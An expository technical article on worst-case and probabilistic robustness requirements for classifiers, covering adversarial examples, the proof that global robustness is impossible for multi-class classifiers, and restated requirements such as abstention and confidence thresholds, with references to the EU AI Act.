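# Worst-case and probabilistic robustness requirements for classifiers, and why they are hard to meet before deployment

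## What the two requirements ask of a classifier before it is deployed

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a loan application "grant" or "refuse". Developers usually train a classifier on examples whose classes people already know, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. A change to the input that no person would think important, such as a faint alteration to the pixels of a photograph, can change the class that a trained classifier returns. Researchers call a classifier robust when small changes to its input don't change its answer.

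A robustness requirement turns that idea into a condition that a classifier has to satisfy. An offline requirement is checked before deployment, without seeing the inputs the classifier will actually receive, and can be either worst-case or probabilistic. A worst-case requirement must hold for every possible input and every allowed change to it. A probabilistic requirement must hold with at least a stated probability, given an assumption about which inputs will arrive. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for offline evaluation and say that nobody can meet either requirement in practice. Whether they are right depends a good deal on exactly how each requirement is worded.

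### Inputs, distances and boundaries

A classifier is a function $f$ from an input space $X$ to a set of classes. Each input is a list of numbers, called features, written $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_m)$. A loan application might have a dozen features. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of test images, has about 3,100, and a photograph from the larger ImageNet collection has about 150,500 at the size Gupta and colleagues used.

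To say that a change is small, one needs a distance between inputs. The usual choice is the $l_p$ family:

$$\|x - x'\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} |x_i - x'_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, and with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity, the distance approaches the largest absolute change to any single feature, and this limit is written $l_\infty$. Another measure, $l_0$, counts how many features changed, regardless of how much. The choice of measure determines which changes count as small. Turning one black pixel white is a tiny change under $l_0$ but the largest possible change under $l_\infty$, while brightening every pixel slightly is the reverse.

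The perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest change to an input, measured in the stated distance, that must not change the classifier's answer. For CIFAR-10, Gupta and colleagues used the $l_\infty$ distance with $\epsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The distance between two inputs can be measured in ways other than comparing pixels. For semantic robustness, a separate model maps each image to a point in a smaller space, where images of similar things lie close together, and two images count as similar if their points are close. For individual fairness, the inputs describe people, and the classifier must treat people with similar features similarly. Gupta and colleagues treat all of these as cases of one property with different distance measures.

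An adversarial example for an input $x$ is another input $x'$ that lies within the radius of $x$ but that the classifier assigns to a different class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's answer changes. It may differ from the true class boundary, where the correct label changes.

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, take inputs with a single feature, which can be any real number, and two classes, 0 and 1. The training data consist of five points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 belong to class 1. From these the free software library scikit-learn produced the rule

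$$f(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ 0.93198992\,x - 0.64735516 \ge 0, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The answer switches from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, $x \approx 0.6946$, and the rule classifies all five training points correctly. If the true label changes only once, the training data narrow the location of that change only to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The learned boundary is almost at the top of that range.

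The rule puts the training point 0.7 in class 1. If we allow a radius of 0.1, the input 0.65 lies within it but gets class 0, so it is an adversarial example. The five points don't show whether class 0 is an error, because nobody has labelled 0.65. Under the definition, an input within the radius is adversarial if its class differs from the training point's, even though that class is sometimes correct.

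### The worst-case requirement

Local robustness concerns one given input. A classifier is locally robust at $x$, for radius $\epsilon$, if

$$\text{for every } x' \in X: \quad \|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x).$$

In words, the classifier gives one answer on everything within the radius of $x$, so $x$ has no adversarial examples. Global robustness extends the condition to the whole input space:

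$$\text{for every } x, x' \in X: \quad \|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x).$$

The worst-case requirement, taken literally, is global robustness. Its formula looks almost the same as the one for local robustness, but it covers far more. Proving local robustness at ten thousand photographs establishes it only at those photographs, while global robustness must also hold at every photograph that nobody has taken yet.

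Neither formula includes the correct label. A classifier that labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, and keeps that label under every small change, is locally robust at that photograph. A classifier that returns the same class for every input is globally robust at any radius, but it is useless. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore restrict their argument to classifiers that output at least two different classes. When correctness also matters, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius.

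What counts as "every possible input" also depends on an assumption about the inputs, and Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three. Inputs may be unconstrained, so that any point in the space counts, including images of pure static. Explicit rules may exclude some inputs, such as a record that describes an elderly person but gives a young age. Or inputs may follow a probability distribution, which someone specifies or infers from the training data. Tools that prove robustness by automated reasoning assume unconstrained inputs, and Izza and Marques-Silva knew of no earlier robustness work that used rules to exclude inputs. Assuming unconstrained inputs makes the worst-case requirement harsher, because a classifier can fail it on an input that could never occur.

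Some definitions relax the output side too. Gupta and colleagues write the condition with a second distance, $d_Z$, between outputs, and a tolerance $\delta$:

$$d_X(x, x') \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ d_Z(f(x), f(x')) \le \delta$$

If any two different classes are distance 1 apart and $\delta$ is below 1, this reduces to the earlier condition. If the outputs are numerical scores, it allows them to change slightly. Izza and Marques-Silva object to that version for classification because a small difference in scores can still mean a different class. With a cut-off at 0.5, for example, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions.

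### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

Gupta and colleagues describe the probabilistic requirement in words: the classifier must be robust with high probability with respect to a given distribution of input data. Written out, with $\mathcal{D}$ for the input distribution and $1 - \alpha$ for the stated probability, one natural reading is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, f \text{ is locally robust at } x \text{ for radius } \epsilon \,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

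The probability here is a share of inputs. An input still counts as a failure if there is even one adversarial example within the radius.

Other work attaches the probability to the perturbation. One input $x$ stays fixed, a random disturbance $r$ comes from a perturbation distribution $\mathcal{R}$, and the requirement is

$$\Pr_{r \sim \mathcal{R}}\big[\, f(x + r) = f(x) \,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

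Under this requirement, an input may have adversarial examples and still pass, provided that random disturbances seldom produce them. Izza and Marques-Silva give a similar condition for inputs that follow a distribution. They hold one input fixed, draw comparison points at random, and require agreement at a target level of confidence. Some definitions also require the class after the disturbance to be correct, while the formula above requires only that it stay the same.

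The same classifier can score quite differently on the two measures. In the one-feature example, with a radius of 0.1 and inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, an input is locally robust if it lies more than 0.1 from the decision boundary. This is true of inputs below about 0.595 or above about 0.795, which make up 80 percent of the total. If the single input 0.78 is disturbed by a random amount, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the answer changes only when the disturbance carries the input below 0.6946. That happens about 7 times in 100, so the probability over perturbations is roughly 93 percent. In the count over inputs, however, 0.78 is a failure, because 0.69 lies within its radius and gets class 0. If the input and the disturbance are both drawn at random, the answer stays the same 95 percent of the time.

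"80 percent robust" and "95 percent robust" can describe the same classifier at the same radius, and papers use the word "probabilistic" for either kind of figure. The right one to ask for depends on where the disturbances come from. Camera sensor noise isn't chosen to cause errors, so a probability over perturbations describes it reasonably well. An attacker who can search for the worst disturbance needs only one, so the 93 percent at 0.78 gives no protection against such an attacker.

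### Who asks for robustness before deployment

The EU's AI Act requires robustness in general terms. Its Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting CVs, scoring credit and assisting in robotic surgery (European Commission, *AI Act*). These systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their safeguards must, where appropriate, deal with adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article sets no distance, radius or probability, and it requires providers to declare accuracy figures but not robustness figures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved their start to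 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I. Its recitals mention the late preparation of technical standards. The Annex III uses include recruitment and creditworthiness, the Annex I products include medical devices and lifts, and the dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The international ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove robustness properties, and Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft on ISO/IEC's own listing in mid-2026. The draft assigns formal methods to "locally varying conditions" and statistical methods to a wider exploration of the input space, which is roughly the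 division between proving local robustness and estimating a probability.

### The claim that neither requirement can be met

A provider who takes Article 15 seriously will have to choose a distance, a radius and one of the two requirements, and then meet that requirement. Gupta and colleagues argue that offline robustness requirements are, in practice, "impossible to achieve". Their objection to the probabilistic requirement is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs assumed offline and the inputs met in use, for which they cite *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) by Taori and colleagues. Their objection to the worst-case requirement is "output transitions near class boundaries", for which they cite *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen.

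Both problems appear in the one-feature classifier. The 80 percent figure assumed that inputs are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If they are distributed uniformly between 0.6 and 0.8 instead, fewer than 3 percent are locally robust, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The worst-case requirement is a problem because the rule has to switch from 0 to 1 somewhere, and inputs just on either side of the switch get different answers.

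Even so, the support Gupta and colleagues give is too weak for the word "impossible". They make the claim in passing in their introduction and offer the two reasons as examples. When they explain those reasons, they say only that distribution shift makes probabilistic robustness "problematic" and that class boundaries make worst-case robustness "tricky". Their purpose is to motivate checking a classifier's answers while it is in use, which they present as a complement to offline methods. They also report that models trained offline for robustness did better in use than ordinary ones, so the requirements may still be worth working towards even if nobody meets them in full.

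The two reasons also differ in kind. If the argument from class boundaries holds, no classifier with more than one answer can satisfy the worst-case requirement, however it is trained. Under distribution shift, a classifier can still meet the probabilistic requirement for the assumed distribution, and the figure measured there can be sound, but that figure becomes an unreliable guide to the classifier's behaviour on other inputs. "Impossible" might therefore be literally true of the worst-case requirement but only loosely true of the probabilistic one.

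Each reason needs its own test. Testing the one about class boundaries requires a proof, then a check of whether the proof still applies when the requirement is modestly reworded. Testing the one about distribution shift requires measuring how much robustness figures change when the inputs change, then determining whether a guarantee can account for that change in advance.

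## Requiring robustness for every input, and why the class boundary rules it out

A classifier that gives at least two different answers can't be globally robust at a given positive radius if any input can be reached from any other in steps no longer than that radius. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside.

### A chain of small steps

Take an input $a$ that the classifier puts in one class and an input $b$ that it puts in a different class. If every point of the input space counts as an input, so does every point on the straight line from $a$ to $b$. Divide that line into $N$ equal steps, with $N$ large enough that no step is longer than the radius:

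$$z_i = a + \frac{i}{N}(b - a) \ \text{ for } i = 0, 1, \ldots, N, \qquad N \ge \frac{\|a - b\|_p}{\epsilon}.$$

If the class stayed the same on every step, then $f(z_0) = f(z_1) = \ldots = f(z_N)$, so $a$ and $b$ would have the same class. But we chose them to have different classes, so the class must change on at least one step. The two ends of that step lie within the radius of each other and get different classes, which violates global robustness.

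The one-feature classifier assigns class 0 to the input 0 and class 1 to the input 1. With a radius of 0.1, we can walk from 0 to 1 in ten steps. The inputs on this walk from 0 to 0.6 all get class 0 and 0.7 gets class 1, so 0.6 and 0.7 are a violating pair. With a radius of 0.001, the walk takes a thousand steps, and the violating pair is 0.694 and 0.695. However small the radius is, the walk contains a violating pair.

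Izza and Marques-Silva state the result for real-valued features and any radius. Their argument also leads to a single input that is not robust at any radius. On the way from $a$ to $b$, there is a furthest point up to which every input has the class of $a$. Every neighbourhood of that point, however small, contains inputs of at least two classes. In the one-feature example, this point is the switching point, which they calculate as 0.69459459. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had already remarked that only a degenerate model could be locally robust at every point.

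*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) contains a proof that a classifier with more than one class can't meet even a weaker requirement, in which the radius may differ from input to input and shrink near the class boundary. Suppose every input had some radius, however small, within which the answer stayed the same. Each class would then be an open set, meaning that it contains a small neighbourhood of each of its points. But a box of real-valued inputs is connected, meaning that it can't be divided into two or more non-empty open sets that don't overlap, so there can be only one class.

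### When the chain exists

The proof works whenever a chain of allowed steps joins the two inputs, even if the chain isn't a straight line. For example, an 8-bit digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255, each step can change every value by up to 8 levels, so 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other of the same size. If a photograph of a cat is faded into a photograph of a dog this way, any classifier that labels the two differently must change its label on at least one of the 32 steps. Izza and Marques-Silva give the general condition for discrete inputs like these, which is that the radius must be at least as large as the smallest possible step. With a smaller radius, no input can change at all, so every classifier meets the requirement.

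The proof fails if there is a gap between the classes that no chain can cross. Suppose a loan application includes a feature that is 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and 0 otherwise. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.1, that feature can't change. A classifier that grants loans to everyone with a guarantor and nobody else is therefore globally robust, even though it gives two answers. Excluding some inputs can also create a gap. If the one-feature classifier only ever received inputs between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.7 and 1, no two inputs within 0.1 of each other would get different classes. The exclusion has to cover disturbed inputs too, because the violation returns if a disturbance can turn 0.7 into 0.65. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, accordingly write that the plain definition makes sense only for distances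 that avoid comparing inputs close to the decision boundary.

Whether a chain exists also depends on the kind of change. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, consider changes such as brightening an image, shifting it or blacking out part of it. Their claim that no non-trivial classifier is globally robust to any non-trivial perturbation is too broad. Brightening does produce a chain, because enough small increases turn every photograph completely white, so a white image links the cat to the dog. Blacking out a fixed square of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre, one of their own test cases, doesn't produce one. A classifier can ignore those nine pixels and sort images by the rest, so its answer stays the same when they go black.

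The outputs also have to be classes. If the requirement only limits how far a numerical score may move at each step, many small shifts can add up to a large difference without violating it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method for verifying this form of global robustness.

The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's training data, size or accuracy, so improving any of them doesn't help. More training data can move the point where the classifier switches labels, but can't remove it. Suppose the correct label in the one-feature example changes at 0.55, and a better classifier switches at exactly 0.55. It never makes a mistake, but it still gives different answers for 0.52 and 0.58, which are within 0.1 of each other.

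### How many inputs lie near a boundary

The chain guarantees only one violating pair, which might not matter among all possible images. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, accept that every classifier has unstable points. But they argue that these points are harmless if they fill only a small part of the input space, and that this part shrinks towards nothing as image resolution rises.

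Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, reach a much less comfortable result. They consider all images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels and a finite number of levels, and any non-empty class that contains at most half of those images. For every $c > 0$, fewer than a share $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in the class keep their class under every change to as many as

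$$2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$$

colour values. For colour images of CIFAR-10 size, $n$ is 32 and $h$ is 3. Setting the share to 1 percent gives $c \approx 1.63$ and a limit of 92 colour values. In other words, altering at most 92 of the 3,072 values is enough to change the class of more than 99 percent of the images in that class. At 224 by 224 pixels, the ImageNet size, the corresponding number is 633 out of about 150,500, or 0.4 percent of the values.

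This follows from how sets of images grow in a network that links any two images differing in one colour value. A set that contains at most half of the images grows quickly when one adds every image within a few steps of it. If a class had many images far from its edge, those images and the ones around them would outnumber the class, which is impossible because they would all belong to it. Dai and Gifford also show that a general bound can't be much stricter, because a classifier that adds up all the brightness values and sorts images by whether the total is above or below half the maximum achieves robustness that grows in proportion to $n$.

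This undermines the argument from shrinking volume. Turnbull and Čevora calculate the volume around one boundary point and its shifted, rotated or reflected copies, but they do not adequately justify extending the result to the whole boundary. For 8-bit images of CIFAR-10 size, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a bound from Dai and Gifford shows that more than 99 percent of such a class lies within a straight-line distance of about 3.7 of another class. Two randomly generated images of that size are typically about 23 apart.

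The count is limited in two ways. For $l_\infty$, the bound rises to the full range of a colour value, so it gives no information about a radius such as 8/255. The count also covers all possible images, nearly all of which look like random static, so it doesn't give a percentage for photographs.

### What a proof at one input establishes

Izza and Marques-Silva draw much stronger conclusions from the impossibility result. Researchers usually test local robustness at inputs from a dataset, as in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. Since every classifier has inputs where local robustness fails, Izza and Marques-Silva argue that a sample either happens to include one of those inputs or leads to a false verdict. They write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", that the competition's findings of robustness are necessarily incorrect,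 and that efforts to certify robustness are futile. They still see a use for the tools, because a search for adversarial examples can also identify which features are enough to explain a classifier's answer.

They illustrate this with the one-feature classifier. Of the five training points, 0.7 lies closest to the switch, at a distance of 0.00540541. At any smaller radius, all five points are locally robust. Someone who tested only those points would declare the classifier robust, although it isn't at 0.69459459.

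They also looked for violating pairs in 13 binarized neural networks, whose internal signals take only two values, because automated reasoning tools can handle larger networks of this kind. Eight classified MNIST handwritten digits and five classified CIFAR-10 images. For each network, they encoded two copies in one logical problem, required the copies' inputs to be close and their answers to differ, and ran a solver. The solver found a violating pair in every network, under both $l_0$ and $l_\infty$, taking between 0.13 and 158 seconds on a laptop.

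The proof already guarantees that such pairs exist, and the experiment shows that they are easy to find. The $l_\infty$ results for MNIST are poor evidence of fragility because the radius was 0.62. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that lets every pixel change by more than half the range from black to white. The $l_0$ results are more striking, since the two inputs differed in a single feature. But the solver was free to pick any images, and the results list only whether a pair exists and how long the search took, so they don't show that an ordinary picture of a digit is one pixel away from a different answer.

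Proving local robustness at selected inputs doesn't establish global robustness. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen add that the input space has too many dimensions for a finite set of neighbourhoods to cover it in practice. For 8-bit images of CIFAR-10 size and an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255, covering the space would take $16^{3072}$ neighbourhoods, a number with about 3,700 digits.

This doesn't make the local proofs wrong, because each one concerns only the neighbourhood of one fixed input. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) frames the verification problem the same way. At 0.7, with a radius of 0.005, local robustness holds because every input from 0.695 to 0.705 gets class 1, and the failure at 0.69459459 is outside that interval. Local robustness can hold even for inputs deliberately placed near a boundary. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes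 how to construct such inputs by starting from a point on the decision boundary, moving a known distance to one side, and then checking that no other part of the boundary enters the neighbourhood. It would be a mistake to present a result about chosen inputs as a result about the classifier. Work on verification often avoids this by reporting results as a share of a dataset, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) does.

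The case against certification has the same weakness. Izza and Marques-Silva rely on a definition from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), under which one can easily obtain, for any input, a guarantee that the prediction is constant within "some set around" it. The definition doesn't fix the size of that set, but Izza and Marques-Silva formalise it with one radius for all inputs, and no classifier that gives two different answers can meet that requirement. If each input may have its own radius, the one-feature classifier has a valid certificate everywhere except at the single point 0.69459459, and the radius grows with distance from that point. One can still object that "any input" includes the exception, and the proof about open sets supports the objection. But a method that returns a radius for each input, and sometimes returns zero, isn't futile.

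### Whether the violations matter

Gupta and colleagues point out that a classifier that fails the worst-case requirement may still be acceptable if the violating pairs never occur in use. This is plausible for images, since a solver that searches the whole input space can return two patterns of static that no camera would produce. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen agree that the requirement could in theory be applied only to meaningful inputs, but this would need a formal description of those inputs. They call such descriptions "generally nonexistent", and nobody has, for example, a formula that distinguishes photographs of cats from everything else.

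This difficulty arises even in narrow applications. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) examines a classifier of anomalies in a space application, where the inputs are histograms. The researchers looked for constraints, such as upper bounds on the values and limits on weighted sums, that described the histograms of each class and guaranteed the right classification for every input that satisfied them. They found suitable constraints for some classes of one anomaly type, but not for another class of that type or for any class of a second type. Some of the limits also excluded real histograms from the dataset.

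One could describe the inputs by a probability distribution instead. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of the input space may be wrong, and that an unlikely input is still possible. Both objections hold if the classifier must be robust for every input. A probabilistic requirement allows rare failures, so only the first objection applies to it.

Even a perfect description of meaningful inputs might not remove the violations. A person can draw a series of digits that starts with a clear 1 and ends with a clear 7, changing the stroke slightly each time. Every drawing in the series is a meaningful input, because a person might write it, and any classifier that recognises both digits has to switch its label between two neighbouring drawings.

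If the correct label changes somewhere along a chain of small steps, a classifier that is always correct must change its answer there too, so it fails the worst-case requirement. Turnbull and Čevora argue that human vision also has unstable regions, using photographs that could show either a dog or a muffin. Dai and Gifford show that drawing a faint outline of a parachute on an image of static adds a recognisable object, even though the change is small by $l_0$ or $l_1$. They conclude that a vision system aligned with human vision should not be robust to every small change.

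This is the strongest objection to the worst-case requirement, because it shows that meeting the requirement would be undesirable even if it were possible. A classifier that met it on a connected input space would return the same class for every input. But the objection applies only to violations at a true class boundary. Turnbull and Čevora also show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels as an airliner after someone adds faint, carefully chosen noise. An ordinary photograph of a pig isn't near the true boundary between pigs and airliners, so the new label is an error. Global robustness ignores the correct label, so it counts the pig and the ambiguous digit as the same kind of violation.

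Gupta and colleagues are therefore right to call the worst-case requirement impossible, at least in its plain form and where a chain of small steps connects the inputs. Because the result is known in advance, failing the requirement isn't evidence against any particular classifier. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen defend checking all inputs because these include the meaningful ones, so a proof for all inputs would cover those too. No such proof is possible for the plain requirement, so they limit their own version to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence.

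## Restating the requirement to leave out inputs near the boundary

Every classifier that gives two different answers on a connected input space must have a boundary where it switches between them. A robustness requirement that such a classifier can meet must therefore exclude some pairs of inputs on opposite sides of that boundary. Researchers have tried letting the classifier decline to answer near the boundary, comparing only inputs that share certain features, and ignoring low-confidence answers.

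### Declining to answer

Leino and colleagues add an extra output, written ⊥, which means that the classifier declines to classify the input. They then redefine global robustness so that a pair involving ⊥ is never a violation:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = f(x') \ \text{ or } \ f(x) = \bot \ \text{ or } \ f(x') = \bot.$$

A chain of small steps from a cat to a dog now has to pass through a strip of inputs, at least $\epsilon$ wide, where the classifier abstains.

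To know when to abstain, the classifier needs an estimate of how far an input is from the decision boundary. Leino and colleagues get one from a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a class score can change as the input changes. If $K_i$ is a Lipschitz bound for the score $s_i$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes $s_i$ by at most $K_i r$. Suppose class $j$ has the highest score at $x$. Within distance $r$, its score can fall by at most $K_j r$, while the score of a rival class $i$ can rise by at most $K_i r$. So they give ⊥ a score of its own,

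$$s_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\,\big[\, s_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\, r \,\big],$$

and the network returns whichever output scores highest. If class $j$ still beats ⊥, no rival can overtake it anywhere within $r$, so the original classifier is locally robust at $x$.

In the one-feature classifier, we can give class 1 the score $0.93198992\,x - 0.64735516$ and class 0 a constant score of 0 without changing any answers. The first score changes by about 0.932 per unit of $x$ and the second doesn't change, so the two bounds are 0.932 and 0. With $r = 0.05$, the classifier abstains whenever the gap between the scores is at most about 0.0466, which happens when $x$ is between 0.645 and 0.745. The inputs 0.65 and 0.7, which violated the plain requirement at a radius of 0.1, now both get ⊥. Any two inputs that still get different classes are more than 0.1 apart.

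Leino and colleagues prove that abstaining at half the radius is always enough. If two accepted inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other got different classes, their midpoint would lie within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier would have to assign it both classes. Abstaining at the full radius gives a stronger guarantee, because the original classifier then assigns the same class to everything within $\epsilon$ of an accepted input. In the example, this doubles the width of the band of refused inputs, which then runs from 0.595 to 0.795.

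A classifier that always abstains meets the new requirement, so a classifier must also abstain rarely to be useful. During training, Leino and colleagues count ⊥ as a wrong answer for every example. This pushes the network towards scores that change slowly, which keeps the Lipschitz bounds small. They calculate each bound by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between its inputs, then multiplying these factors across the layers. The product can be much larger than the true rate of change, which makes the network abstain more than it needs to, and for ordinary networks it is too large to be useful.

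Leino and colleagues prove that a single global bound for the whole input space can, in principle, certify as much as separate local bounds for each input's neighbourhood. If one classifier's local bounds certify a finite set of inputs, there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies them all with one global bound, although training may not find it.

On MNIST, their method correctly classifies and certifies 63 percent of images at a straight-line radius of 1.58. The other 37 percent are wrong answers or abstentions, and the figure doesn't separate them. A later CIFAR-10 network, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), allows a closer estimate of the abstention rate. It classifies 81.6 percent of images correctly when it never abstains, and 70.6 percent are both correct and certified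 at a straight-line radius of 36/255. If it abstained whenever certification failed, it would refuse the 11.0 percent it gets right but can't certify, plus an unknown part of the 18.4 percent it gets wrong, for a total between 11.0 and 29.4 percent. At a radius of 108/255, where 42.5 percent are correct and certified, it would refuse between 39.1 and 57.5 percent. Even that radius is small, since spreading the change evenly over all 3,072 colour values moves each one by only about 2 levels out of 255.

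The same construction works for classifiers that aren't neural networks, as long as there is a way to certify inputs at half the radius. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a cut-off, allows an exact check under the $l_\infty$ distance. The check follows every branch the input could take if each feature moved by up to $\epsilon/2$, and the classifier abstains if those branches end in different classes. When many trees vote, the check is harder because it has to consider combinations of branches across the trees.

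Even when a classifier can abstain, an attacker can use a small change to turn an answer into a refusal. In the one-feature example, 0.75 gets class 1 but 0.74 gets ⊥. If refused inputs go to a person, each one takes up that person's time. If there is nobody to ask, as in a moving car, a refusal may do as much harm as a wrong answer.

### Comparing inputs only within a category

Some requirements avoid the boundary by limiting which inputs count as close. Athavale and colleagues describe two verifiers, one by Khedr and Shoukry and one by Biswas and Rajan, that divide the input space by its categorical features and compare only inputs with the same categorical values. A categorical feature, such as whether a loan applicant has a guarantor, takes one of a few separate values.

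This works if the classifier's answer depends only on categorical features, as in the earlier example where having a guarantor settles the decision. But suppose the classifier grants loans only to applicants who have a guarantor and earn at least 30,000. Two applicants with guarantors, one earning 29,999 and the other 30,001, get different answers even though they are in the same part of the space. That part therefore still contains a boundary, and the impossibility proof applies there.

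Photographs have only colour values as features, so there is nothing to divide by and the requirement stays the same. Athavale and colleagues conclude that the two verifiers can handle only fairness, that is, whether a sensitive attribute such as gender affects the answer. For robustness, the definition must allow the class to change when only continuous features change.

### Finding the lowest safe confidence

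Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep every input in the requirement but ignore answers with low confidence. They define confidence $c(x)$ as the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. For a threshold $\tau$, their requirement is

$$c(x) \ge \tau \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ for every allowed perturbation } x' \text{ of } x.$$

They look for the smallest $\tau$ at which the requirement holds for a given class, instead of choosing $\tau$ in advance, and call this value the minimal globally robust bound.

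In the one-feature classifier, an input's confidence is 0.932 times its distance from the decision boundary. At a radius of 0.1, an allowed change can reach the boundary from any input with confidence up to about 0.0932, so the minimal bound is just above that. This bound excludes everything between 0.595 and 0.795, the same band that the classifier refuses if it abstains at the full radius. It also excludes the training point 0.7, whose confidence is only 0.005.

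A real network has too many inputs to do this calculation by hand. VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, searches for the most confidently classified input whose class an allowed change can still alter. The minimal bound lies just above the network's confidence on that input. VHAGaR writes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which only some of the variables must be whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input. Each hidden neuron in these networks is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a 0-or-1 variable records which case applies. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, which the second copy doubles.

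VHAGaR reduces the search by using dependencies between the two copies. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so it needs only one variable instead of two. A first-layer neuron that receives the pixel with a positive weight can't have a higher value in the perturbed copy. Such relations carry over from layer to layer and rule out many combinations before the solver tries them.

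VHAGaR uses an adversarial attack to give the solver a better starting point. Ordinary attacks look for a harmful change to a known image, but this problem has no particular image to attack. VHAGaR therefore starts from up to 10,000 inputs with widely different confidences and adjusts both the inputs and their perturbations to find inputs that have high confidence but still change class. The best one found gives a lower bound on the answer, and the solver then narrows the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

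Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. With a three-hour timeout, the average gap between its upper and lower bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, a general verification tool they adapted for the task. The highest confidence a network could reach ranged from 3.3 to 147, so comparing the two averages is more informative than looking at either alone. In the results they list by network and perturbation, Marabou's average upper bounds were all higher than the highest confidence any input could reach. A threshold that high excludes every input, so Marabou had usually proved nothing useful when it stopped.

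Developers can also limit the requirement to particular mistakes. They might accept a perturbed image of a dog being labelled a cat, but not a truck. In one MNIST network, blackening a 5-by-5-pixel square near the centre couldn't turn a "5" into a "4" if the confidence was above 2, but ruling out a change to "0" required confidence above 13.

### Using softmax confidence

The size of a score gap depends on the network's internal scale. In their 2024 work, Athavale and colleagues instead use softmax, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

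$$\text{softmax}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \ldots + e^{s_n}}.$$

The confidence $c(x)$ is the largest of these numbers. The requirement is that if one input has confidence above $\tau$, every input within the radius must have the same class:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ c(x) > \tau \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = f(x').$$

Most verification tools check statements about one run of a network, but this statement compares two runs. Athavale and colleagues use self-composition, which treats two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network that an existing tool can check. They use Marabou, which can't handle the exponentials in softmax, so they replace softmax with an approximation made of straight-line pieces.

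The approximation gets worse as the number of classes $n$ grows. Apart from a small error from the straight lines themselves, it can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}.$$

This is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a three-class network at some threshold, the tool has to search for violations at a threshold about 0.17 lower. The proof that the method is reliable assumes approximated confidence above 0.5, but for ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the lower threshold would never be above 0.5. Athavale and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

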